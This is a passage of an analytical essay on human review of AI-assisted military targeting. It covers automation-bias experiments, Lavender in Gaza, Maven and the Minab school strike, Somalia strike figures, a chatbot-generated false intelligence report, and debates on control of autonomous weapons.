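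But a reviewer can approve fewer of a machine's proposals without identifying which ones are wrong. Suppose software makes 1,000 nominations, 900 correct and 100 wrong, and a reviewer who distrusts it rejects a fifth of them without examining any. She rejects about 180 correct nominations and 20 wrong ones, so about 80 errors still get through. Her restraint prevents 200 attacks, but she hasn't deliberated, and the remaining attacks are as likely as before to hit the wrong target. To know whether the Israeli participants were distinguishing right recommendations from wrong ones or were merely suspicious, one would need to compare how they responded to each kind.

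Trusting a human officer more than software could also be a mistake. If the officer's information is no better than the software's, a reviewer may approve a strike on the officer's recommendation that they would have refused on the software's. If the officer passes on the software's conclusion as his own, the reviewer could also lose the suspicion of software that had protected the target.

### What reduces over-reliance

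A reviewer who must record her own view before seeing the machine's advice can't simply adopt the machine's view. Holbrook and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and colleagues on planning healthy meals, in which interventions that made people think analytically reduced their overtrust in AI. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that requiring a period of thought before the advice appears, or showing the advice only on request, might also help with decisions to kill.

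This remedy was not enough in their own experiments, where every participant answered before hearing from the robot and most of those it contradicted still deferred to it. The participants in the aircraft experiments also answered first. None of these experiments compared people who answered first with people who saw the advice first, so answering first may still have helped. It is likely to work better if a disagreement prompts the reviewer to look at the evidence again. A reviewer with no evidence left to consult can only choose between her memory and the machine's advice.

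**Training.** The cadets' results are encouraging, and the nine-country survey suggests that deep familiarity with AI reduces reliance on it. But in the same survey, people with a little knowledge changed their answers more often than people with almost none, which is a reason for caution about short courses. Practice at the task may be as useful as lessons about AI. People who had identified the practice aircraft well were less easily swayed, although this could reflect natural ability or confidence as much as practice. All these findings compare different kinds of people, so training a randomly chosen half of a group and testing everyone afterwards would give stronger evidence.

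Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested. Comparable civilians changed theirs about equally often in both cases. In the full nine-country sample, the description mainly affected people who already had above-average trust in AI. So people can use information about reliability, and some training may help them do so.

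The danger is that people will believe the description even if it is false. In these experiments, the researchers chose right and wrong suggestions at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one, yet participants relied on it more. They never saw an actual error rate. A reviewer would learn much more from "wrong in one case in ten on roads like this one" than from "extensively tested", but these experiments don't show how she would use that information. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues propose testing displays that show the software's confidence in each label.

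In the Israeli experiments, features that explained the system's recommendations reduced algorithm aversion. This helps when a recommendation is right, but a convincing explanation for a wrong one may persuade a reviewer to drop a justified doubt. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the advice and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. If the software identifies and opens the photograph it used, the reviewer can check it herself, whereas a statement that the truck "matches known launcher characteristics" mostly gives her a reason to agree.

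Lyell and Coiera's finding about consistently accurate automation suggests that planted errors could improve reviewers' checking as well as measure it, because reviewers would encounter mistakes often enough to keep looking for them. Commanders would need safeguards to ensure that nobody acted on the planted errors. The experiments described here did not test whether planting errors improves checking.

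### What laboratory tasks leave out

Participants in all of these experiments knew that their decisions would not kill anyone. Real stakes might make a reviewer more careful, or more eager to share the responsibility with a machine. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures, was not especially stressful, and needs repeating with trained personnel. The Australian participants complained that the clips were repetitive and lacked urgency. Their session lasted about 20 minutes, whereas a reviewer in a war may be ten hours into a shift.

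Participants also decided alone and had nothing to lose by refusing. A real reviewer may have a commander waiting for an answer, a daily quota and colleagues who approve everything. Kahn and colleagues note that if an army directs staff in its procedures to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, bad results can follow even if no individual shows automation bias. A survey that people take alone can't detect this problem.

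The aircraft experiments could measure only one kind of automation bias, in which people accept a wrong suggestion. They couldn't measure a second kind, in which people miss something because the machine didn't flag it. In targeting, the second kind could be just as deadly. If software marks every armed man in a video but not the child behind the wall, a reviewer may check each mark carefully and never search the rest of the picture.

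The experiments also contained far more errors than an armed force would tolerate in a working system. Holbrook's robot gave its advice at random, and the advice in the aircraft task was wrong about half the time. Frequent errors are convenient for researchers because, if software were wrong once in 100 cases, only about one participant in nine would see an error in 12 rounds. But people are probably worst at catching rare errors, so tests of this length are least useful for studying the reliable systems that armed forces would most like to trust.

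## Human approval of machine-selected targets in Gaza, Iran and Somalia

Israel and the United States have both used software to find or rank targets in recent wars, and say that people still decide whether to attack. These people work under pressures that no survey experiment reproduces, such as a long list of targets and a commander who wants to finish it. Journalists have reconstructed several approvals, relying mostly on unnamed officials. Neither government has released the records that would let outsiders check these accounts.

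### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 +972 Magazine, run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, described an Israeli decision-support system called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group and had marked as many as 37,000 of them as suspected fighters. Staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% correct. If the whole list had the same error rate, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

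The officers said that after this check the army let them treat Lavender's output almost as an order. One of them spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

Checking only whether each target is a man would miss nearly every error. Suppose a list of 1,000 names includes 100 people by mistake, five of them women. The reviewer would remove the five women but approve the 95 men listed by mistake. Giving the reviewer an hour per name wouldn't help unless he used it to find out whether each man was a fighter.

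The Israeli army denied the officers' account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether somebody was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to verify each target independently. The two accounts of what Lavender did contradict each other, but both sides could be right about the approvals, because the army described what its rules required and the officers described what they remembered doing.

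Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong. In a footnote to their study of West Point cadets, they cite later reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin of the Washington Post and conclude that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted in their rules of engagement. They don't examine the dispute further.

On this reading, the errors came from the evidence threshold commanders set, not from officers failing to apply it. Under the formula W / (W + H), attacking at 90% certainty makes sense only if wrongly killing someone is at most nine times as bad as wrongly sparing a fighter. A sample that is 90% correct doesn't establish that everyone on the list met a 90% threshold. If half the names were 98% likely to be correct and the other half 82%, the average would be 90%, but half the list would fall below the threshold.

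The two explanations call for different remedies. If hurried officers approved names without proper checks, more time or more reviewers might have saved some of the people whom Lavender had wrongly marked. If commanders knowingly accepted one error in ten, slower officers applying the same standard would have approved much the same list. Such a decision may also explain why approvals could be quick in Gaza even though Israeli personnel were wary of software in the experiments with a replica targeting system, since an officer's private distrust matters little once orders have set how much certainty is enough.

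The 10% figure also covers only mistaken identity. Even a perfect list of fighters would not have protected civilians near the targets. According to the officers, early in the war the army was willing to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one junior fighter.

### Two kinds of software called Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into its analysis of surveillance data. Google was an early partner, but it withdrew after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter opposing the work, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. Palantir then took over.

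The name "Maven" now refers to both a set of computer-vision models and a Palantir platform called the Maven Smart System. The models pick out objects such as vehicles in drone video, and American forces had them in Somalia, Iraq and Syria from the end of 2017. The Maven Smart System gathers information from many sources on one screen, and American forces used it in the war with Iran. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a book about the project, describes the platform as Google Earth for war, with white dots that carry details such as coordinates and whether an object is friendly.

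Staff can use the Maven Smart System to plan a strike by clicking and dragging. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that it can suggest targets, help staff prioritise them, and work out the fuel and munitions required. The system also uses large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, to summarise documents. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a "program of record", which gives it a long-term place in the military's plans. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy in Focus, credits it with supporting almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

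### How an elementary school stayed on the target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. But in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, officials who took part in the inquiry described a series of missed opportunities, beginning years before the war.

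The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. By 2017 the school had its own entrances and walls separating it from the compound. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The American database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database, which targeting staff relied on. The analyst had no effective way to get this evidence, which might have saved the school, to the people who would choose the targets.

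As the war approached, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high priority. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier wars, staff had taken hours to prepare such lists and assess how each target served the operation's aims. With Maven, they did much of this work in several minutes.

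Some Central Command staff thought that Maven would flag stale or contradictory intelligence, though it isn't clear why. At Minab, the staff seem to have relied on this check, which the software wasn't performing. The aircraft experiments couldn't measure this form of automation bias, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site before the attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut several of these teams by about 90%, leaving fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. The military had also decided not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews were never compulsory, but they had become routine in recent years, after the Biden administration expanded the teams' work in response to the 2021 strike in Kabul. Reviewers would have mapped the civilian surroundings,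 assessed who was likely to be there and looked for less dangerous ways to attack.

A reviewer whose job was to look for civilians might well have caught the mistake, though this is uncertain. The school operated openly, and Albergotti notes that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

A target usually also goes through imagery specialists, lawyers, operational commanders and launch crews. If they all worked from the same database entry, they could have done their jobs conscientiously and still approved the strike. A lawyer, for example, could give a sound legal answer about bombing a Revolutionary Guard facility that no longer exists.

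Minab was a case of deliberate targeting, in which planners choose a target in advance from a list. The school was a fixed site, so the planners could have waited another day to look at recent images much more easily than the crews of the Vincennes or the Patriot batteries could have waited. The officials say the hurry came from the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise the targets.

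### People, software or both

Less than three weeks after the strike, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that people were to blame. They said analysts had failed to recognise changes in satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. On this account, the site probably came from a list that the United States had compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. AI was mostly helping with unknown or moving targets, not with fixed ones already on the list.

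Palantir denies that its software was at fault. According to the Los Angeles Times, a spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the data in the system or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

All of these accounts are compatible with a wrong database entry that people had failed to correct. The Pentagon officials add that Maven sped up the preparation of targets and led some staff to believe that something else was checking the entry. Those staff may have counted on such a check even if Palantir is right that its contract never promised one. Two people familiar with the contracts said that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that users often form their own idea of what such tools do.

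United Nations investigators said the United States had a duty to check the target. They concluded that it had not taken every practicable step to confirm that the school was a military target, and judged this worse than negligence. On that view, an attacker can't excuse its failure to check a target by saying it expected the software to do so.

Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because software could have examined the satellite images more closely or searched the internet. This is plausible, but Central Command already had an AI-enabled system and still struck the school, apparently because nobody had set the system to look for evidence against its own targets.

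Palantir has since added something like this. According to a person familiar with the work, new features in Maven re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. They have already caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many bad targets the features miss or how many false alarms they raise, so it's hard to judge how much protection they add. The belief that Maven will catch stale intelligence did harm at Minab, and the new features could strengthen that belief among staff because it will now be correct some of the time.

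### Why 86 seconds is not the review time

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, an average of about one every 86 seconds. That rate does not show how long anyone considered the school, because reviewers can work in parallel and can start long before an attack.

If 2,000 targets are under review at any time and reviewers finish 1,000 a day, each target spends two days under review on average. Most of that time may be waiting, so the two-day figure doesn't measure how long anyone spends examining a target.

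Albergotti's sources say that reviewers usually recheck planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can request a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. It isn't known whether anyone requested one for Minab. The Pentagon hasn't published the number of reviewers, so nobody can calculate the review time per target from the number of strikes. If 20 reviewers each worked 12 hours a day for two days on 1,000 targets, they would have had about 29 minutes per target, while two reviewers would have had less than three.

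In remarks that Democracy Now! broadcast, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months. He said that in the war with Iran, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Even if that person worked 12 hours every day, they would have had about five minutes per target.

Sankar's company sells the software, so he has a reason to make the saving sound large. He also didn't specify which part of the planning he was describing, and his figure probably leaves out the lawyers' work and the years that analysts spent building the lists. If he is roughly right, the concern about speed doesn't depend on the 86-second figure. In five minutes, a person can check that an entry is complete but can hardly find out whether the building has changed since the entry was written.

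The total time spent on a target can also be misleading. The Minab site had been in American files for years, and at least one analyst had studied it. A five-minute review with a recent satellite image might have protected the school better than another month of work based on the old classification.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Minab is a single strike, so it can't show whether software makes mistakes more or less common. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars published jointly with the Intercept, Shabibi (2026) tried to answer that question for an earlier US campaign in Somalia. Manson had reported that Maven's computer vision arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, a Somali airbase that housed US special forces. Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in the country since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after.

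Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of the analysis, gives these figures, to which the deaths per strike are a simple addition:

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

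At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

The evidence that each strike became more dangerous to civilians is fairly weak. On these fractions, about nine strikes harmed civilians in the earlier period and a little over 30 in the later one. If the true risk per strike had not changed, chance would produce a difference between the fractions at least this large about a quarter of the time. The increase in the number of strikes is much too large to attribute to chance.

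But Maven was one of several changes. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Each of these changes could have increased the number of strikes, the danger of each strike, or both. Because the new rules came before Maven, the "before" period includes some strikes under them, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

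Shabibi points out that software that finds targets faster would probably lead to more strikes. But so would letting commanders strike with less evidence and fewer signatures. A better test would compare Somalia, where deaths per strike rose by about a third, with a country where Washington loosened its rules at the same time but didn't send Maven. If deaths per strike rose by half in that country, Somalia's rise would be comparatively small, and Maven might have helped limit it. If they stayed level there, Maven would be more likely to have contributed to Somalia's rise.

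The count of civilian deaths is also in dispute. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in Somalia in more than a decade, a woman and a child killed by an air strike in April 2018. The command's internal documents listed seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. A comparison using the official count would show zero casualties before Maven and two after, too few to support any conclusion. Airwars gives minimum figures, so its totals may be too low, but it also relies on reports from places that are hard for investigators to reach.

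It is also unclear how well the software worked. Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book, reports that the first Maven models' detection accuracy was below 30% in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. If that attitude extended to approving strikes, it could have endangered civilians however accurate the software was.

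Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, is well supported. Anyone who promises that AI will make strikes more precise has to explain why the Somali figures moved in the opposite direction. Those figures don't establish that Maven made anything worse.

### A correct detection in Barisha

Shabibi also describes an October 2019 attack in Syria in which Maven's contribution is easier to trace. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, and most American surveillance was focused there. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was on his way home from an olive press with two friends. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm.

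The US military rejected Barakat's claim that he and his friends were civilians it had harmed, and it never released the results of a second review. Even if his account is right, the software was correct in the narrow sense that there was a vehicle on the road. Detecting the vehicle is part of the "find" step of an attack. People still had to establish who was inside, and they had little time during a raid in which American troops might have been in danger.

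Better detection can therefore put civilians at risk even when it is accurate. Without Maven, the observers would apparently have overlooked the three men, and nobody would have had to decide whether to attack them. If the vehicle had been carrying fighters to the compound, the same detection might have saved American soldiers. The commander lacked evidence to tell whether the vehicle was carrying civilians or fighters, and a model that spots vehicles doesn't provide it.

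### The report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes a case in which people caught an AI error before anyone used force. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

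An analyst at Special Operations Command had given a chatbot intercepted communications and open information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into an intelligence report and sent it out, as The Indian Express recounts in *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered how the analyst had produced it and stopped the operation. One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war".

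The officials succeeded because they checked the report's sources. They had an unusually strong reason to do so, because a mistaken boarding could have led to fighting with a nuclear power. The harm from wrongly acting, W, was therefore enormous, and the evidence threshold was correspondingly high. An officer approving one of 1,000 targets in Iran had no comparable reason to single out the school in Minab for a second look.

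The earlier stages are less reassuring, because the report travelled through the military and set forces in motion before anyone found out that a chatbot had identified the cargo. The report's format probably helped it spread. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable. The analyst put a guess into the standard form, which removed the most obvious reason to doubt it. A note at the top saying that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have prompted the check days earlier.

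The story comes from CNN's unnamed sources, and other outlets repeated their claims without confirming them independently. CNN couldn't determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product, and the military didn't respond to its questions. One source said similar errors had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community. Another, quoted in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, complained that there is "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop will prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly troops.

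### The missing comparison group

Human approval did little good when the person approving saw only a label. Central Command's staff saw a site labeled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the officers in +972 Magazine's account saw a person labeled as a suspected fighter. Neither label included the information that would have shown it was wrong. The officials who stopped the boarding did better because they asked where the label had come from. These cases give good reason to doubt that requiring approval protects anyone by itself, and some reason to think that access to the underlying evidence does.

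They are much poorer evidence about whether approval works in general, because journalists learn about strikes from their results. The deaths of 123 children at a school attract investigators in a way that a reviewer removing a target from the list does not. Looking only at disasters makes every safeguard seem useless, since all the safeguards must have failed for a disaster to happen. The Chinese ship could make review seem more reliable than it is, because it became a story only after somebody caught the error. Even many such stories wouldn't show what share of errors reviewers catch.

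The cases also do not show what would have happened without the software. The wrong entry for Minab was older than the Maven Smart System, and a larger staff working by hand might have copied it onto the same list, or might have noticed the football pitch. If Maven supported almost all the American strikes in Iran, there are hardly any strikes without it in that war for comparison, and those few were probably unusual in other ways.

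The US military may not be able to make the comparison even internally. A spokesperson told Airwars and the Independent, which were investigating a deadly air strike, that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular strikes (Airwars, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026). So the first requirement is a record, for every strike, of what the software proposed, what the reviewer saw and what the reviewer changed.

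With such records, the United States would have data on enough strikes to learn a good deal. If software doubled the share of attacks on the wrong target from 1% to 2%, detecting the increase reliably would take about 2,300 comparable strikes with the software and 2,300 without it, far fewer than the total in Iran. Investigators would also have to find the errors, which is difficult when the first assessment of a strike so often misses civilian deaths.

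A military could avoid that difficulty by testing the human review instead of the software. It could choose half of its proposed targets at random, have people re-examine them using recent images without seeing the software's recommendation, and compare how many targets it cancelled in each half before launch. Independent checks of the cancelled targets would show whether the extra reviewers had removed schools or had just become reluctant to approve anything. With one person left on its civilian-harm team, Central Command couldn't have examined 1,000 targets before the first day, but examining a random sample would have shown how many errors the rest were likely to contain.

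No international agreement is likely to require this soon. In November 2026, governments met at the United Nations to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Bot Mutiny, the definition under discussion covers only systems that both select and strike a target, so it would exclude Maven, which relies on a person to order the attack.

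## Weapons that choose targets after launch

The definition under discussion at the United Nations covers weapons that attack without anyone approving the target. If a commander sends such a weapon to look for truck-mounted rocket launchers near a farmhouse, nobody decides to attack a particular truck. People can still deliberate about the attack, but only before launch, when they have to guess which trucks the weapon will find.

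### Decisions made before launch

Engineers make the earliest of these decisions. They choose the sensors, which limit what the weapon can detect, and the examples used to train its software to recognise a rocket launcher. Testers and lawyers then judge where armed forces may use the weapon, and staff officers write rules of engagement. Finally, a commander sets the search area, the time limit and the types of target.

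Choosing a weapon's settings before launch can be more deliberate than deciding at the moment of attack, as it was for the naval staff who spent weeks on rules for a ship's defences. But planners must find settings that suit every situation the weapon will meet.

The evidence threshold for firing, W / (W + H), depends on the harm of wrongly firing (W) and of wrongly holding fire (H), both of which can change after launch. Suppose launchers are about to fire on a town, so wrongly holding fire is as bad as wrongly firing. The commander sets the software's threshold at 0.5 and launches a weapon that will search for two hours. After 20 minutes the last residents leave the town, and wrongly holding fire becomes only a ninth as bad as wrongly firing. The threshold should now be 0.9. A crew that heard the news could become more cautious, but a weapon out of contact will keep using 0.5.

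### Extending the user's will

Wood (2026), a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that people can control a weapon meaningfully even when nobody can guide or recall it. In his view, a weapon carries out a process that a person started and makes no decisions itself. That person controls the weapon if they understand it well enough to foresee and limit what it will do. Wood calls such weapons "will-extending". If a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in a map square and launches a weapon that can do so, he has willed the destruction of each vehicle, including those he never saw.

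Wood borrows a distinction between a "policy loop", in which people write the rules the weapon follows, and a "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. He thinks control requires a human only in the policy loop.

His main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from building sites, or use it over farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving heavy machinery. The commander can also require several sensors to agree, or load a list of markings that identify what the weapon must not attack.

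Requiring sensors to agree adds little protection when they share a weakness. If each of three sensors mistakes one civilian vehicle in ten for a tank, and their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong about only one vehicle in 1,000. But a bulldozer is large, loud and heavy, so all three may mistake it for a tank. The two Patriot batteries that reported the same false missile also shared a weakness.

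Wood thinks decision-support systems can be worse than autonomous weapons because people often defer to their recommendations. An officer who does this stops making a moral choice, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon must think through the whole attack in advance. On this view, using a weapon with a human off the loop could involve more deliberation than using one with a human in the loop.

That is plausible if the commander is careful and the approver is careless, but either kind of system can have careful or careless users. For example, Israeli personnel in the experiments with a replica targeting system were wary of its recommendations, and a commander could launch an autonomous weapon on its default settings without asking who lives in the search area. Wood assumes competent users acting in good faith, so his argument shows that people can exercise control before launch, but not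 that armed forces usually do.

He also objects to Human Rights Watch's demand for human control over individual attacks, which he calls a ban "in disguise". Taken strictly, the demand would forbid missile defences that armed forces have used for decades.

### Judgement across the whole engagement

Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, comes to a similar conclusion. He thinks the debate concentrates too much on the final moments of a strike. Because people design a weapon, give it a mission and decide where and when to use it, he says that a human is always in the loop. He wants the Pentagon to define human judgement across the whole engagement and to state what a commander must do before activating the weapon. His proposal has four parts:

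- **Certification.** Operators would take a course and pass simulated missions, and one organisation would be responsible for training and doctrine.
- **Authority.** Written policy would say which commanders may use which weapons. A division might control those that fly deep into enemy territory, and a battalion the less controversial ones.
- **Restrictions.** Staff would complete a checklist covering flight paths, attack areas, target types and how long the weapon may operate without human contact.
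- **Accountability.** Investigators with technical expertise would examine attacks on unintended targets and share what they learned, perhaps through a database like the one for aviation accidents.

Deveraux wants to define the loop so broadly that no weapon could be outside human control. The phrase "under human control" would then apply equally to a weapon a commander restricted to an empty desert for ten minutes and one he released over a city for a day. The checklist is more useful than the definition because an inspector can find out whether a commander set a time limit.

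Even so, people can complete a checklist without looking for reasons not to attack. Deveraux would accept lawful planning by a trained and certified staff as enough human judgement to launch the weapon. The target file that five people signed without asking a question might meet that standard.

Deveraux's examples also show how much depends on the target description. He suggests that commanders could cut an enemy supply route by letting drones attack any group of three or more vehicles. That description would have fit the three-vehicle civilian convoy that American helicopters attacked in Uruzgan. He also suggests finding enemy headquarters by looking for tents with heavy radio emissions, but a field hospital or a relief camp could fit that description too. Deveraux would confine such weapons to areas that the enemy is believed to control, so civilians' safety would depend on whether that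 belief was correct and current.

### When something changes after launch

Suppose a commander sends Wood's anti-tank weapon over a valley at midnight, with orders to attack tanks for two hours. At one o'clock a tank crew stops and raises a white flag. The weapon's radar, microphones and vibration sensors can't detect the flag. The weapon may not attack if the crew has turned off the engine, because the tank is quiet, but it will probably attack if the engine is still running. The commander never wanted to kill people who had surrendered, but the weapon can carry out only the part of her intention that she could express as shape, sound and weight.

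The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system under meaningful control must respond to the moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. In reply, Wood describes a similar problem with a smart thermostat. It cools an office because its owner is wearing a thick sweater, even though a visiting colleague could fall ill in the cold. Wood says that the owner still controls the thermostat and may simply have forgotten about the colleague.

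This seems right if the owner knew about the visit. But if the colleague arrives unannounced, when the owner can no longer change the setting, the colleague still falls ill even though nobody has forgotten anything. Wood's kind of control helps establish who is responsible for the result, but it doesn't let anyone change that result in response to new information.

Wood points out that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air. Having a person choose the target does not solve this problem. The naval officer who fired cruise missiles at Khost in 1998 had a specific target, but he couldn't recall the missiles after launch, and bin Laden had gone elsewhere.

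The risk depends largely on how much can change between the last human look and the impact. Suppose civilian vehicles enter the valley at random, on average once every ten hours. If r is the number of arrivals per hour and t is the time in hours, the chance that at least one vehicle arrives is 1 − e^(−rt). Quadrupling the area roughly quadruples r if the traffic is evenly spread:

| Search area | Time after the last human look | Chance that a civilian vehicle arrives |
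|---|---|---|
| The valley | 5 minutes | 0.8% |
| The valley | 2 hours | 18% |
| Four times the area | 2 hours | 55% |

Most of these vehicles would survive if the weapon could tell them from tanks. But limiting a weapon to certain types of target does little to protect someone standing next to a real one. If a family walks up to a tank to ask for help, a weapon that correctly identifies the tank may still kill the whole family.

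Deveraux would mainly keep autonomous weapons out of situations where surrender arises. The Pentagon could, for example, forbid autonomous attacks on people on foot. He cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow, a critic of these weapons, who concedes that machines could plausibly recognise surrender in several kinds of warfare and that in some roles they would seldom need to. Deveraux expects that software will eventually handle surrender on land too.

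Only the restrictions among his four parts would help the tank crew much, because training and written authority come before the flag goes up and an investigation comes after the deaths. An operator could switch the weapon off if the data link still works. Deveraux proposes "minefields" of circling drones that a commander could turn off to let civilian traffic through, but he would also let them keep attacking when communications fail and nobody could turn them off.

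On-board targeting software can also make an attack more restrained, depending on what it replaces. A missile that flies to fixed coordinates will hit whatever is there, but one that must first recognise a rocket launcher might not strike a school bus parked in the same place. But if the software replaces a crew watching the target, it removes people who might have noticed a family nearby or a white flag.

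### Defence against missiles

A missile-defence system in automatic mode chooses its targets after people switch it on. Those people have already decided where to put it, what counts as a threat and when to allow automatic fire. The system's choice is also limited because few harmless objects fly towards a warship at the speed of a missile.

Deveraux gives two reasons why this defensive use causes so little controversy: the defenders may have only seconds to react, and a supervisor appears to be in charge. He doubts the second reason, because the operator may trust the machine too readily and have no time to intervene, so he thinks people contribute most beforehand, by setting the limits and deciding when to turn the system on. In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the software's criteria for a threat were too broad, which shows that these earlier decisions can also be wrong.

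A missile can't surrender, and little can change in the few seconds before an interceptor reaches it. The main danger to civilians is that an airliner will enter the defended area while the system is on. Switching to automatic fire only during an attack reduces this danger, but crews are most likely to need automatic fire when it is hardest to tell what is in the sky.

Public performance figures show little about how well these weapons avoid attacking the wrong targets. Raytheon, which makes Patriot, says that five countries have used it in more than 250 combat engagements. That total doesn't show how many interceptors hit their targets or how many targets were friendly. A more useful figure would be the number of wrongful engagements for every 1,000 friendly or civilian aircraft that passed within range.

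### Drones that carry on when the link is cut

A remote operator can restrain a weapon only while the data link works. In Ukraine both sides jam these links, and a small drone that loses its pilot's signal may crash or fly on without hitting anything. Software can allow a drone to continue its attack without that signal. According to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct human control.

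The software can take over in two very different ways. In one, the pilot has chosen a particular vehicle, and the software only keeps the drone pointed at it for the last few hundred metres. A person has approved that attack, though nobody can call it off if a civilian appears. In the other, the pilot sends the drone towards an area, and the software finds a target there. TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano* describes Ukraine's Saker Scout as able to search for set types of military target without human confirmation, and says Russia reportedly uses its Lancet drones in a similar way.

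Jamming changes what the software should be compared with. Suppose an army launches 100 drones and jamming cuts the link to 60 of them. Pilots choose the wrong target in 5% of their attacks and software does so in 10%. If every drone that can attack does so, the results are:

| Arrangement | Right targets attacked | Wrong targets attacked | Drones that don't attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots only | 38 | 2 | 60 |
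| Software takes over when the link fails | 92 | 8 | 0 |

The software is twice as likely as a pilot to choose the wrong target, but no pilot is available for those 60 drones, so the choice is between the software and no attack. Using the software adds 54 correct attacks and six wrongful ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrongful attack is less than nine times as bad as forgoing a correct one. That might be true in trenches that civilians left long ago, but it is much less likely in a town.

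The army may also have other options. It could use artillery, which could kill more civilians than the software would, or drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't disrupt. If an army lets software take over when jamming cuts the link, its enemy gains some influence over which attacks happen without human approval, because the enemy decides where to jam.

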